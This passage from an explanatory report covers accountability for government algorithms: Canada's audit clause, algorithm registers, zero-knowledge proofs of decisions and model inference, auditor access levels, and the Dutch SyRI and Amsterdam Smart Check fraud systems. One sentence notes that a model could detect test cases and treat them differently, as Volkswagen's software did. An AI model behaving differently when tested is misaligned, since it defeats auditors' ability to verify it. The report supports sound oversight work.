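At Level I, the department had to publish the assessment, test the model for bias, monitor the results, tell claimants how to challenge a decision and publish a general explanation of common results. It did not need an expert review, a public notice or a human decision in each case. Three more risk points would have put the system at Level II, which would have required an expert review and a public notice.

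A low rating is understandable for a model that mostly saves officers from pointless work. But if the model is wrong about a claim, the claimant may miss a benefit increase they were due. They can ask about the file, but without a notice they may not know to ask.

### Law, openness and audit in one policy

Departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage, before they develop or buy anything. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests asking them whether the program has the legal authority to go ahead, and whether a supplier's trade secrets could stop the department from testing its software. The directive requires departments to consult their lawyers but not to publish the advice. Robodebt began even after government lawyers had warned that income averaging might be inconsistent with the law.

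For transparency, departments publish the completed assessment online in English and French before launch, along with the expert review or a plain-language summary of it. At the higher levels, they must also include an explanation with any decision to refuse someone a benefit. The 2023 text required departments to release government-owned custom source code, with exceptions for highly classified data and material exempt under the access to information law. That would presumably have covered a Canadian equivalent of BOSCO. But the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a proposal for the 2025 amendments, left out this duty and added that publication should protect intellectual property.

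The audit right applies at every level. Under the 2023 text, a department that uses proprietary software must ensure that:

- it receives and safeguards every released version of the software;
- the government can access and test those versions when a specific audit, investigation or court case requires it, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure;
- the government can authorise outside parties to review and audit them.

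The 2024 proposal kept the rights to access and audit, and the current assessment tool still refers departments to that clause.

Keeping every version solves a problem that arose with New York's DNA software, which its developers changed after it went into use. An auditor in Canada should be able to examine the version that produced a disputed decision, even if the supplier has since updated the software.

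One weakness of the clause is that it refers to "software components" without mentioning source code, so a supplier might argue that a working copy of the program is enough. An auditor could test such a copy but could not read its rules, and Nathaniel Adams found the undisclosed function in New York by reading the code. Italy's Article 30 expressly requires the source code, and a careful Canadian department would name it in the contract too.

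The audit right also belongs to the government rather than to the people affected. A claimant who suspects an error can't have an expert examine the system unless the department agrees or a court orders it. The department may be reluctant to authorise an audit that could show it has been making wrong decisions for years.

### Why the contract should come first

A department has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. Several suppliers may want the work, and each can include the cost of an audit in its bid. Once the department depends on one supplier's product, that supplier can refuse an audit or charge a high price to allow one.

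Agreeing on the terms early can also prevent delays in court. In the Pickett case, New Jersey could have settled most of the disputed inspection terms in its contract with the company.

An audit clause is also fairer to suppliers than the Italian Council of State's view that anyone who sells software to the state accepts disclosure. Suppliers can see what they are agreeing to before they bid, and a confidential audit doesn't disclose their trade secrets to the public.

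The directive provides for safeguards against leaks but doesn't list them, so the supplier and the department have to work them out. A supplier could reasonably ask that auditors sign a confidentiality agreement, have no ties to its competitors and work on a secure computer. It could also ask to read the report before publication and remove details of the code, and it could charge for its staff's time. But it should not be able to choose the auditor or suppress the findings, and it should not demand an automatic penalty like the one in TrueAllele's terms.

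Departments will find it easier to get such terms for custom software than for standard products. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) studied the federal government's public list of 409 AI systems. External vendors developed 38 per cent of them, and Microsoft alone accounted for 46. Many are office tools that the directive doesn't cover. But if a department wants to use a standard product to assess visa applications, for example, a large company may refuse to change its usual licence for one customer.

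According to the Government of Canada's guide, a department that cannot meet a requirement can ask an internal government board for an exception. This is sensible in an emergency. But if the board routinely excused departments whose suppliers refused an audit, the audit clause would bind only suppliers already willing to accept it.

### Who checks the departments

Departments were slow to start publishing assessments. An early report by The Logic, *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust*, found only two completed assessments.

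By April 2024 the government had published 18, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University, had identified 303 automated tools, nearly all of them in the federal government. She spent two years compiling the list from news reports, parliamentary documents and access to information requests.

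Comparing 18 with 303 exaggerates the problem. The Treasury Board replied that many of the tools had no direct effect on people or businesses. One, for example, tracks invasive plants. But the list also included tools that sort visa applications, and so little information was public about many of the tools that an outsider could not easily tell how many of the 303 needed an assessment.

The government published its own list, the AI Register, in November 2025. Das and colleagues found entries from 42 of its more than 200 departments and agencies, and few completed impact assessments. They could not find Chinook, software that the immigration department uses to process visa and permit applications, though they say it may be listed under another name. About a quarter of the entries lacked information on what data the system used. They examined only the register's descriptions, so their study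 does not show how well the systems work or whether officials use them properly.

Some of the gaps may be temporary, because the Government of Canada calls the register an early version and plans to replace it after consulting the public. It compiled the register from existing material, including impact assessments and its answers to parliamentary questions and access to information requests.

The Treasury Board Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance, and it also maintains the questionnaire and helps departments complete it. The directive does not assign an independent regulator to check their answers. The Treasury Board can impose any penalty that the Financial Administration Act allows. The directive does not require departments to report whether they have used the audit right, and the register has no field for it, so the public cannot learn from either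 whether an outside auditor has ever examined a supplier's software under the clause.

### Records that nobody made

An audit right is less useful if the department never recorded what it wanted the software to do or how well it worked. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the American law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed 42 open records requests in 23 states to test how much the public could learn about predictive algorithms. The requests covered six programs used by state and local governments, including PredPol, which predicts where crimes are likely to happen, and the Public Safety Assessment, which helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial.

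Brauneis and Goodman wanted to know which policy choices the programs contained and whether they were useful and fair, but in almost every case the agencies did not provide enough information to tell. The main obstacle was that agencies had often failed to create suitable records and had not insisted that their contractors explain how they developed the software. Some trade secret claims were also too broad, but secrecy was a smaller obstacle.

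Open records laws generally give access only to documents that already exist, so abolishing the trade secret exemption would have left many of the questions unanswered. Brauneis and Goodman concluded that governments could become much more transparent without releasing code if they recorded what they wanted from an algorithm, how they put it into use and how they tested it. Agencies create some of these records before launch when they complete Canada's assessment.

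The problems of missing records and trade secrets overlap, however. An agency that never asks its supplier for documents can refuse a request for them because it does not have them, as the Houston school district did while also claiming trade secrecy. If the contract requires the supplier to deliver its documentation, the agency can no longer give that reason, and only the secrecy claim remains in dispute.

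The study covered only six programs, chosen partly because they were widely used and well reviewed, so it can't show how often records are missing across government. But less prominent programs probably attracted less scrutiny, and their records may well be worse.

### What public registers tell readers

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms that public bodies use. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, and a later survey counted 34 registers in the European Union. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports both facts and examines the information two German platforms give their readers.

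The researchers turned a proposal for a national German register into checklists and marked each item as present, partly present, absent or impossible to check from outside on two platforms. The first, Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), lists AI in public administration. By May 2026 it described 115 active systems and another 205 at some stage of planning or retirement. The other, Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform"), had 1,305 entries, but it promotes research and industry, so its gaps are weaker evidence about government.

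Both platforms covered basic facts reasonably well, such as a system's purpose and the organisation responsible for it, but covered risks much worse. The government platform has fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty, without explanation, for every system the researchers analysed. Readers cannot tell whether the agency found no serious risk, kept its assessment private or never made one.

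Agencies also decide for themselves whether to add a system. The researchers found no entries from Germany's federal police or its federal criminal police office, despite credible reports that German law enforcement uses AI. Someone who finds no police systems listed could wrongly conclude that none exist.

Peljto and colleagues acknowledge that their charts weight every checklist item equally, so a missing logo counts as much as a missing fundamental rights assessment. The empty risk fields are therefore better evidence than the overall scores. A register could easily address the empty fields by requiring agencies to explain them.

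Nieuwenhuizen's research on Dutch registers, which the German study reviews, had similar results. More than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, only 5 per cent of entries included a fundamental rights assessment, and watchdogs found the information of limited use. But filling in an entry made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how to manage its risks. This can help even if the public never reads the entry, as long as officials answer honestly.

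## Accountable Algorithms: proving compliance without disclosure

An audit clause like Canada's assumes that someone outside the department will examine the software. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), written by computer scientists and legal scholars, argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision was fair. It proposes that an agency publish cryptographic evidence that it applied one fixed rule to everyone. Anyone could check the evidence, while the rule and the applicants' data stayed secret.

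This seems to remove the conflict with trade secrecy, since nobody would have to see the supplier's code. But a refused applicant usually wants to know more than the evidence shows.

### Why published code may not be enough

Even experts miss errors in code that anyone can read. The Heartbleed security flaw, which put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming mistake in open-source software and went unnoticed for two years. With machine learning, the code may contain only the training method, not the rule the software derived from the data.

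A reader who understands a published program still can't tell whether the agency used it in a particular case. Kroll and colleagues point out that American voting systems have often run updated software instead of the certified version. New York's DNA laboratory apparently did much the same.

Kroll and colleagues call the proposal's goal procedural regularity. The agency must apply the same rule to everyone, fix the rule before knowing whom it will affect, and be able to reproduce each decision. If the rule involves chance, nobody with an interest in the result may control the random numbers. Kroll and colleagues accept that a rule can meet all these conditions and still be bad policy.

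"Accountable Algorithms" presents its tools as a way to supplement transparency and auditing, not replace them. Publishing a rule is still simpler if nothing about it needs to stay secret.

### Committing to a rule

The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope left in public view. A simple version uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma gives a completely different string, and there is no practical way to find another file that produces the same string.

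1. The agency saves its rule as a file and generates a long random number.
2. It calculates the hash of the two together and publishes it, for example in an official gazette, before deciding any cases.
3. If someone later disputes a decision, the agency gives the court the file and the random number.
4. The court's expert recalculates the hash and compares it with the published one.

If the two hashes match, the agency has not changed the rule since it published the commitment.

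The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the rule. Suppose the only secret is an income limit between $10,000 and $30,000, in whole dollars. An outsider could hash all 20,001 possible rules in moments and see which one matched. Adding a random number of 256 binary digits makes that search infeasible.

A published hash would have helped defendants in New York. When the laboratory added its undisclosed function, the hash would have changed, and defence lawyers would have known that the program was no longer the version in the validation study. They would still have needed the code to find out what the change did.

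An agency can also lose the file, refuse to produce it or commit to a meaningless one. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the overseer could then assume the worst about its contents, as courts may do when a party destroys evidence. This gives the agency a good reason to keep the file, but the applicant may never learn which rule the agency used.

### Proving the result

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information. The agency commits to the rule, the applicant's data and the result. It then proves that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed result. If the commitment to the rule is the same in every case, the agency has applied the same rule to everyone.

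To see roughly how this works, take a benefit of $600 a fortnight, less half of any earnings above $200. For a woman who earned $300, the program calculates:

- earnings above the limit: 300 − 200 = 100
- reduction: 100 ÷ 2 = 50
- benefit: 600 − 50 = 550

The agency's software writes each step as an equation, commits to the numbers and combines the equations into a few larger ones. The person checking the proof then chooses random points at which these must hold. If the agency had changed the 550 to 450, a false equation would have to hold at points the agency could not predict, and the chance of that is negligible. Random masking keeps the answers from revealing the woman's earnings or the agency's limit. In practice, a hash usually generates the random points instead of the checker, so the agency can publish one proof that anyone can check later.

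An agency can also prove that a rule has a particular property. For example, it could show that an applicant would have received the same score if her recorded gender had been different. This wouldn't rule out discrimination. A hiring model that ignores gender can still disadvantage women if it rewards long periods in one job, because some women leave work to have children.

### The US visa lottery

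Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the Diversity Visa Lottery as it worked in 2017. Each year the State Department offered 50,000 permanent resident visas to people from countries with relatively few recent immigrants to the United States. It divided applicants into six regions, put each region's applicants in random order and selected people from the top of each list. Those who passed the eligibility checks received visas.

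Some applicants suspected that the government favoured certain people. That suspicion could endanger winners, since others might take a visa as a reward for secretly helping the United States. The department had also initially announced incorrect results for the 2012 lottery because of programming errors and lax management.

Publishing the code would not have settled these doubts. The program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so running it again would have produced different winners. A full check would also have needed the list of applicants, many of whom would not want others to know they had applied.

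Under the proposed redesign, the department would:

1. publish a commitment to the program long before the lottery;
2. publish commitments to all the applications, and to a random number of its own;
3. hold a public ceremony to draw another random number, much as state lotteries do;
4. combine the two numbers into a seed, from which the program calculates all its other random numbers;
5. announce the winners with a zero-knowledge proof that they follow from the committed program, the applications and the seed.

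The order of these steps matters because officials who knew the seed before they committed to the applications could rearrange them so that a favoured person won. If officials could choose the seed alone, they could run thousands of draws in private and announce the one they liked. In one case of insider cheating, a court convicted an employee of the American Multi-State Lottery Association who had installed software on the computer that controlled a draw and used what he learned to buy winning tickets.

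With the redesign, a court could rerun the lottery and get the same winners. But the department might still have added invented applicants to the list and given their places to people it chose. Kroll and colleagues admit it is harder to prove that every entry belongs to a real applicant, and suggest borrowing methods from secure electronic voting.

The lottery is a favourable example because Congress has already published the rule, so the proof only has to protect the applicants' privacy and nobody has to obey a secret law. With a vendor's fraud model, the rule itself would be secret.

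### What a valid proof leaves open

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that even a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification is lawful or good policy. For example, Australia's Department of Human Services could have published a commitment to income averaging and proved that it had applied the formula correctly, but debts that rested only on the average would still have been unlawful.

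Programmers could come closer to proving that their software is legal by first turning the statute into a precise specification. But legislators often leave a law vague, sometimes because they can't agree on the details, and courts work out its meaning in later disputes. Kroll and colleagues therefore want agencies to design software that courts can review after a decision. They also warn legislators against leaving programmers to fill the gaps in the law.

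The proof also doesn't check whether the input data is accurate. If a teacher enters the wrong qualification on a confusing form, her score will be wrong, but the software can still prove that it calculated the score correctly from what she entered. She might notice the mistake if she can see her own data, but Houston teachers' scores also depended on other people's records.

A valid proof also does not help the public understand a secret rule. A refused applicant would learn that the agency had treated her like everyone else, but not why it had refused her. Hicks (2022), in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, argues that people must be able to contest the rules that code enforces. A driver can break a speed limit and defend the decision in court, but a person without the right password cannot log in. Florida's online benefits form created the same kind of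 barrier by offering no option for a relative applying on behalf of a child. Hicks therefore favors tools that give people evidence they can use in a dispute, rather than bare assurances that a system complied with its rules.

Kroll and colleagues do provide for disputes. A court could order the agency to reveal the committed rule and data, under a protective order if necessary. But the applicant first needs a reason to sue, and a certificate that the computer worked correctly might discourage her from suing even if the rule is wrong.

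### Proofs for machine learning models

Proving a calculation takes far more computing power than performing it, which used to make proofs impractical for all but small models. The computing power needed has fallen quickly. *NanoZK* (2026) compares systems that prove one run of a language model the size of GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On similar processors, one system takes 67 minutes and a newer one takes 21.8 seconds.

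*Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports a proof for a tiny language model on a laptop, while *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives times for a much larger one. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured six proof systems themselves. The lengths below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| What the proof covers | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Source |
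|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of a tiny language model | 0.25 million | 14 seconds | 0.5 seconds | *Jolt Atlas* |
| One run of Gemma 3 on 1,024 tokens | 270 million | 21 minutes | 5 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| One run of Llama 2 | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes | 2.4 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| One step of further training on 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 5.5 minutes | 47 seconds | Xia and colleagues |

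The 270-million-parameter model took longer than the 7-billion-parameter one because the proof systems and computers differed. Faster methods are arriving. Xia and colleagues cite a company, Attestable, that reports proving a 31-billion-parameter model's output at 53 tokens a second on one graphics processor, about 20 times faster per token than an earlier system's published figure for a 13-billion-parameter model.

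Many government programs are much smaller than these models. Even at 14 seconds each, a laptop could prove 100,000 decisions in about 16 days. At 6.5 minutes each, one machine would need about 15 months, though several could share the work. Computing time is probably not the main obstacle for a simple eligibility program or a small scoring model.

An agency also doesn't have to prove every decision. It could commit to all of them and produce proofs only for disputed cases or a random sample, an approach that Xia and colleagues discuss for AI services. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that full zero-knowledge audits best suit checks that an auditor requests. In its framework, proofs are evidence that the auditor then assesses against the regulations.

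"Accountable Algorithms" mentions Volkswagen, whose engine software behaved differently during emissions tests. A proof could prevent one version of this deception by showing that the model an auditor examined also made a later decision. It would not stop a single model from detecting test cases and treating them differently.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a lighter method that commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only the values along one path through the model. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds. The proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and checking one path presumably gives less assurance than checking the whole calculation.

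A proof that a fraud model calculated a score correctly doesn't show which past cases the model learned from, or whether those cases reflected biased investigations. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving how it produced one output, because training takes far longer and often involves random choices.

Proof software can contain errors. In one modified program that Xia and colleagues tested, someone could change the model's weights without invalidating the proof, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim. An outside expert would have to examine the proof software as well as the model.

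Certificates of accuracy or fairness also depend on the test data. A result on test data known in advance may not hold for new cases. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable for this reason, and they recommend using fresh, independent data.

### What auditors can find at each level of access

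A zero-knowledge proof answers a question that someone has already formulated. An auditor also has to look for faults nobody expected, and the chance of finding them depends on the auditor's access. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, describe a common way to classify access, which the first column of this table follows:

| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
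|---|---|---|---|
| Outside-the-box | Specifications, test reports and other documents | A written rule that conflicts with the law | Code that departs from the documents |
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Wrong results in the cases examined | Rare faults, and the cause of those found |
| Grey-box | Some of the inner workings | Some causes of wrong results | Faults in the hidden parts |
| White-box | The whole system, including a model's weights | The rule or weight that causes an error | Mistakes in complicated code |

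Black-box access works well for common faults. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 1 applicant in 500. A random test case has a 499 in 500 chance of missing the fault, so the chance that it appears at least once in n cases is:

1 − (499/500)ⁿ

| Random test cases | Chance that the fault appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 18% |
| 500 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 86% |
| 1,500 | 95% |
| 2,300 | 99% |

The auditor therefore needs about 1,500 cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. For a fault that affects 1 applicant in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000. The test cases must resemble real applicants, and someone must work out the correct answer to each from the law. A single wrong result may also look like an isolated mistake.

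Someone reading the code might find the same fault in an afternoon, for example by noticing a line that refuses anyone with a widow's pension without checking their income. The reader could then confirm the fault with one test case. Kroll and colleagues add that if the code treats a class of inputs identically, one test can cover the whole class.

Auditors without the code can still improve their chances of finding a fault by knowing where to look. Suppose widows make up 1 in 100 applicants and the program wrongly refuses a fifth of them, which again comes to 1 applicant in 500. An auditor who tests only widows needs 14 cases for a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault, so complaints or knowledge of the benefit rules that point to widows can help more than hundreds of random tests.

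Auditors can read a program's code and still miss errors, as outside experts did with the DNA program STRmix. To audit a statistical model, auditors also have to run it on suitable data, so white-box access is most useful when it includes a working copy of the system.

### The data an audit needs

To find out whether a system treats groups differently, auditors need data about many people. Agencies may hold some of it back to protect privacy, and Zaccour and colleagues studied how much this harms an audit. They trained models on two American data sets, one on 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and the other on health insurance coverage among 221,702 people in New York State. They then simulated audits for racial differences with three kinds of data:

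- totals of right and wrong predictions for each group;
- individual records with the model's predictions, or the means to obtain them;
- individual records without predictions, so the auditors had to build their own copy of the model.

The totals worked surprisingly well, usually remaining reliable even after the researchers added random noise, a technique called differential privacy that makes it hard to learn anything about one person. They became unreliable mainly when the noise was extremely strong or the sample had fewer than 5,000 people. Totals can also be enough to prove a case. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used them to examine the Dutch tax authority's childcare allowance algorithm, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination.

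Small samples of individual records were less reliable. In one test, the model labelled Black people as likely reoffenders 7 percentage points more often than white people. More than 10 per cent of 1,000-person samples showed a bias against white people instead, as did 25 per cent of 500-person samples. An agency that gives auditors a few hundred records can appear cooperative while making a real disparity hard to find.

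Missing information can be just as misleading. Auditors who ran the model themselves could do without its least important inputs, but losing a single important one could change their conclusion. Zaccour and colleagues note that missing information may have affected ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, the software that produced Loomis's risk scores.

Auditors who had to rebuild the model needed far more data. In the parole example, they would have needed about 160 per cent more records than the full audit set contained to get reasonably reliable results. Some groups have no better option than rebuilding the model. In 2023 the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net reconstructed the family allowance fund's fraud detection model and tested it on invented profiles, because it had no case records and could not query the real model.

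These simulations were easier than most real audits because the auditors knew each person's race and the correct outcome, and they tested only whether results differed between two groups. Real agencies may not record race, and a fraud office knows the correct outcome only for the people it has investigated. The sample sizes are therefore better used as a rough guide than as a standard for every audit.

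Another weakness of totals is that the agency under audit usually calculates them. If the agency had cryptographically committed to its case records as it made each decision, it could later use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the totals came from those records, without disclosing the records themselves. The auditor could then rely on the arithmetic, but would still need individual records to find out why one group fared worse.

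## SyRI and Smart Check: two Dutch welfare fraud systems

The Dutch government would not show even a court how its national fraud detection system, SyRI, picked out suspects, because it feared that people who knew the method would game the system. In 2020 the court ruled against the law behind SyRI. Amsterdam gave journalists the code of its own system, Smart Check, and ran the journalists' tests on real applicants' data. The city dropped Smart Check in 2023 after a disappointing pilot. Trade secrecy was not the issue in either case.

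### How SyRI selected people

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "risk indication system") combined records from several public bodies to find people who might be breaking benefit, tax or labour law. Parliament gave it a statutory basis from January 2014. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other bodies could jointly ask the social affairs minister to run a SyRI project. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits, and the judges found it hard to think of personal data that would not qualify.

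Each project had four steps:

1. The participating bodies sent their records to a foundation that handled the data, which replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
2. Software compared the coded records with a risk model and picked out possible cases.
3. The foundation restored the names in those cases and sent the data to the ministry's inspectorate.
4. Analysts there decided which cases deserved investigation, and the minister issued a risk report on each.

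The risk model assigned points for each indicator (a fact that could suggest fraud). Rarer indicators were worth more points, and only people who reached a cut-off score became possible cases.

A SyRI risk report could stay on a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could request it, but it could not by itself justify a penalty. The government announced each project in its official gazette. It had no duty to tell people that it had issued a report on them, so they could find out only by asking. The state had launched five projects under the new law and confirmed that it had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it regarded as problem areas.

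### Why the law failed

Several civil rights groups sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them. They relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with this right only if the interference has a proper basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. The court answered the questions this raised as follows:

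| Question | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Was the law clear and accessible enough? | Left open |
| Did SyRI serve a legitimate aim? | Yes, combating fraud protects the country's economic wellbeing |
| Was there a pressing social need? | Yes, the state put welfare fraud alone at €500 million to €1 billion |
| Did the law strike a fair balance between that aim and private life? | No |

SyRI failed on the last question because nobody outside the government could check it. The claimants described a dragnet that used deep learning. The state said SyRI compared existing facts using a simple decision tree. The judges could not tell who was right because the state withheld the model and its indicators and gave no other verifiable evidence. They assumed that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the law allowed it.

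This secrecy made it hard for people to defend themselves against a risk report and left the court unable to judge whether the law guarded against discrimination. A model that combines so much data can pick up on poverty or an immigrant background without anyone intending it. The claimants added that searching only in poor neighbourhoods turns up more irregularities there, which seems to justify more searches.

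No independent body decided beforehand whether a project justified combining so many files. Each participating body assessed only its own data. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice was not binding.

Unlike Robodebt, which applied a rule that the law did not permit, SyRI had its own statute. The Dutch ruling shows that a statute may not be enough to make a system lawful if it leaves the system impossible to check. In this case, lawfulness depended partly on transparency and outside review.

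The court did not require the government to publish the model, however. It said the law failed without insight into the model "or at least without further legal safeguards to compensate". This suggests that parliament could perhaps have kept the indicators secret if an independent body had examined them. The judges also refused to order the government to release the models from two projects, and said the claimants could use a separate procedure in the administrative courts. The provisions on SyRI still lost their binding force for the claimant groups and the people they represented.

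### Can people game a fraud model?

The state's worry deserves a serious answer, because fraud detection targets people who are already hiding something. The worry is also more plausible if SyRI was a simple decision tree, as the state described it, because people can exploit a short list of rules more easily than a model with hundreds of inputs.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, define gaming as behaviour that makes people look more deserving of a good result than they are. They argue that disclosure seriously increases this risk only if four conditions hold:

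- the system relies on imperfect signs of what it is trying to measure;
- people can change those signs;
- the change is worth the cost to them;
- the change improves their result without making them any more eligible.

People are therefore not gaming the system if they respond by following the rules or by correcting an error that would have led to an undeserved refusal.

The Dutch government had already given examples of SyRI's indicators in the bill's documents and in court. For most of them, both an honest and a dishonest response are possible:

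| Indicator | Honest response | Dishonest response |
|---|---|---|
| The tax authority knows of a bank account that the welfare office does not | Declare it to the welfare office | Hide it from the tax authority too |
| Someone receives a single person's benefit and a couple's healthcare allowance | Correct whichever claim is wrong | Change the true claim to match the false one |
| A bank balance grows very quickly | Declare the money | Keep it in cash |
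| Someone rents several garages and registers several vehicles in a short time | Declare any income from them | Use a relative's name |

Publishing the first indicator would probably do more good than harm. Many people would declare the account, and those who hid it from the tax authority would be taking a further risk. The second indicator may also flag honest mistakes, which people could correct before they built up a debt. The last indicator supports the state's argument best, because using a relative's name is easy and does not change the person's real income.

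In an earlier Dutch project, in 2005, officials used an even weaker sign, water consumption, to check the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. A recipient who secretly lived elsewhere could presumably have evaded the check by leaving a tap running.

SyRI was also allowed to use some facts that people cannot change, such as past fines. Disclosing that a model uses past fines might embarrass the government, but it would not help anyone cheat.

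The exact points are more sensitive than the list of indicators. Suppose an undeclared account is worth 30 points, several garages 15 and several vehicles 15, and the cut-off is 50. A man with all three scores 60. If he knows the points, he can lower his score to 45 by putting the vehicles in his brother's name and keep the undeclared account, whereas the list alone would not tell him which change is enough. A government could therefore publish the indicators that people cannot easily manipulate, and keep the points and the cut-off confidential.

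This still would not justify keeping the model from a court. As Cofone and Strandburg point out, the gaming argument assumes that the people being assessed will see the information, so one answer is to show the sensitive parts only to an auditor or oversight body. The state could have had independent experts test whether SyRI's indicators pointed to fraud and report their findings without listing the indicators. The state told the judges that the inspectorate had validated the model, but gave them no way to check.

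The four conditions are also hard for an outsider to apply, because judging whether people can manipulate the indicators requires knowing what the indicators are. A public body that claims people could game its system should at least have to explain that risk, indicator by indicator, to someone independent.

### Skewed errors as a reason to disclose

Cofone and Strandburg also ask why a public body might exaggerate the danger. A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts for another but has its own interests and knows more about what it is doing. Here the public is the principal and the body that runs the algorithm is its agent. An official who misses a large fraud may be criticized in the press, while a wrongly investigated claimant seldom attracts attention. The body therefore has a reason to accept too many false alarms, and secrecy prevents the public from noticing.

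The proposed remedy starts with an error profile, a table showing how often a system makes each kind of mistake and how the mistakes fall on different groups. Publishing it reveals neither the inputs nor the weights, so it should not help cheats or competitors. If the errors are strongly skewed towards one type or one group, the law would presume that further disclosure is necessary unless the agency shows otherwise. Disclosure could come in stages. An earlier draft of the article, *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, suggests publishing error rates while showing the code only to regulators.

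An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. If one group makes up about a fifth of the population, a system that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases might be right only 65 per cent of the time for that group and 97 per cent of the time for everyone else.

A skewed error profile is not always a flaw. Cofone and Strandburg accept that wrongly denying food stamps to a poor family does more harm than wrongly granting them, so a good system might deliberately make more mistakes of the second kind. Their presumption is therefore rebuttable.

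They are equally suspicious of trade secrets. A company that sells a product to many customers may need secrecy to recover the cost of developing it, but this reason is weaker when a government has already paid the company to develop the system.

The proposal depends on knowing the right answer in each case, so a fraud office would also have to check a random sample of people the model did not flag. It must use the law to determine the right answers, because otherwise a scheme like Robodebt could appear to have very low error rates. The office must also choose which error rate to compare, and Amsterdam's figures show that the comparison depends heavily on that choice.

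### What Amsterdam built

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen new applications for welfare benefits. Caseworkers were already sending suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), reported by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

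The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate effect for each input, and sometimes for pairs of inputs, and adds the effects together. A reader can therefore see how much each input raised a person's score. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the designers tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

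Most of these inputs would be hard to game. Applicants cannot change how often they have moved or whether they have received benefits before. They could understate their assets, but that would break the rules whether or not they knew how the model worked.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application with a score above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes three weaknesses in the training data. Past investigators may have been biased, and the city admitted that the label "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice.

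Smart Check did not reject anyone automatically. One employee had to confirm that a flagged application needed investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a national list of government algorithms.

### The clients' objections

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest group representatives, advised the city on welfare.

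City staff presented the model to the council in late 2021. After further meetings, the council called for an end to the project in March 2022. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, members considered it discriminatory to treat a person's age as a sign of fraud, and they objected to the use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. They also found it disproportionate to process so much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities.

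The council estimated that about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, which strengthens its last objection. Suppose a model catches 80 per cent of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 applications, it would flag 24 of the 30 fraudulent ones and 97 of the 970 others. Four out of five flagged applicants would not have committed fraud. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt if nobody corrects them.

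The city removed age and several other variables but continued with the project, and the council stopped taking part. Elected city councillors had even less influence because they learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, when the city was about to start the pilot.

### Four ways to measure bias

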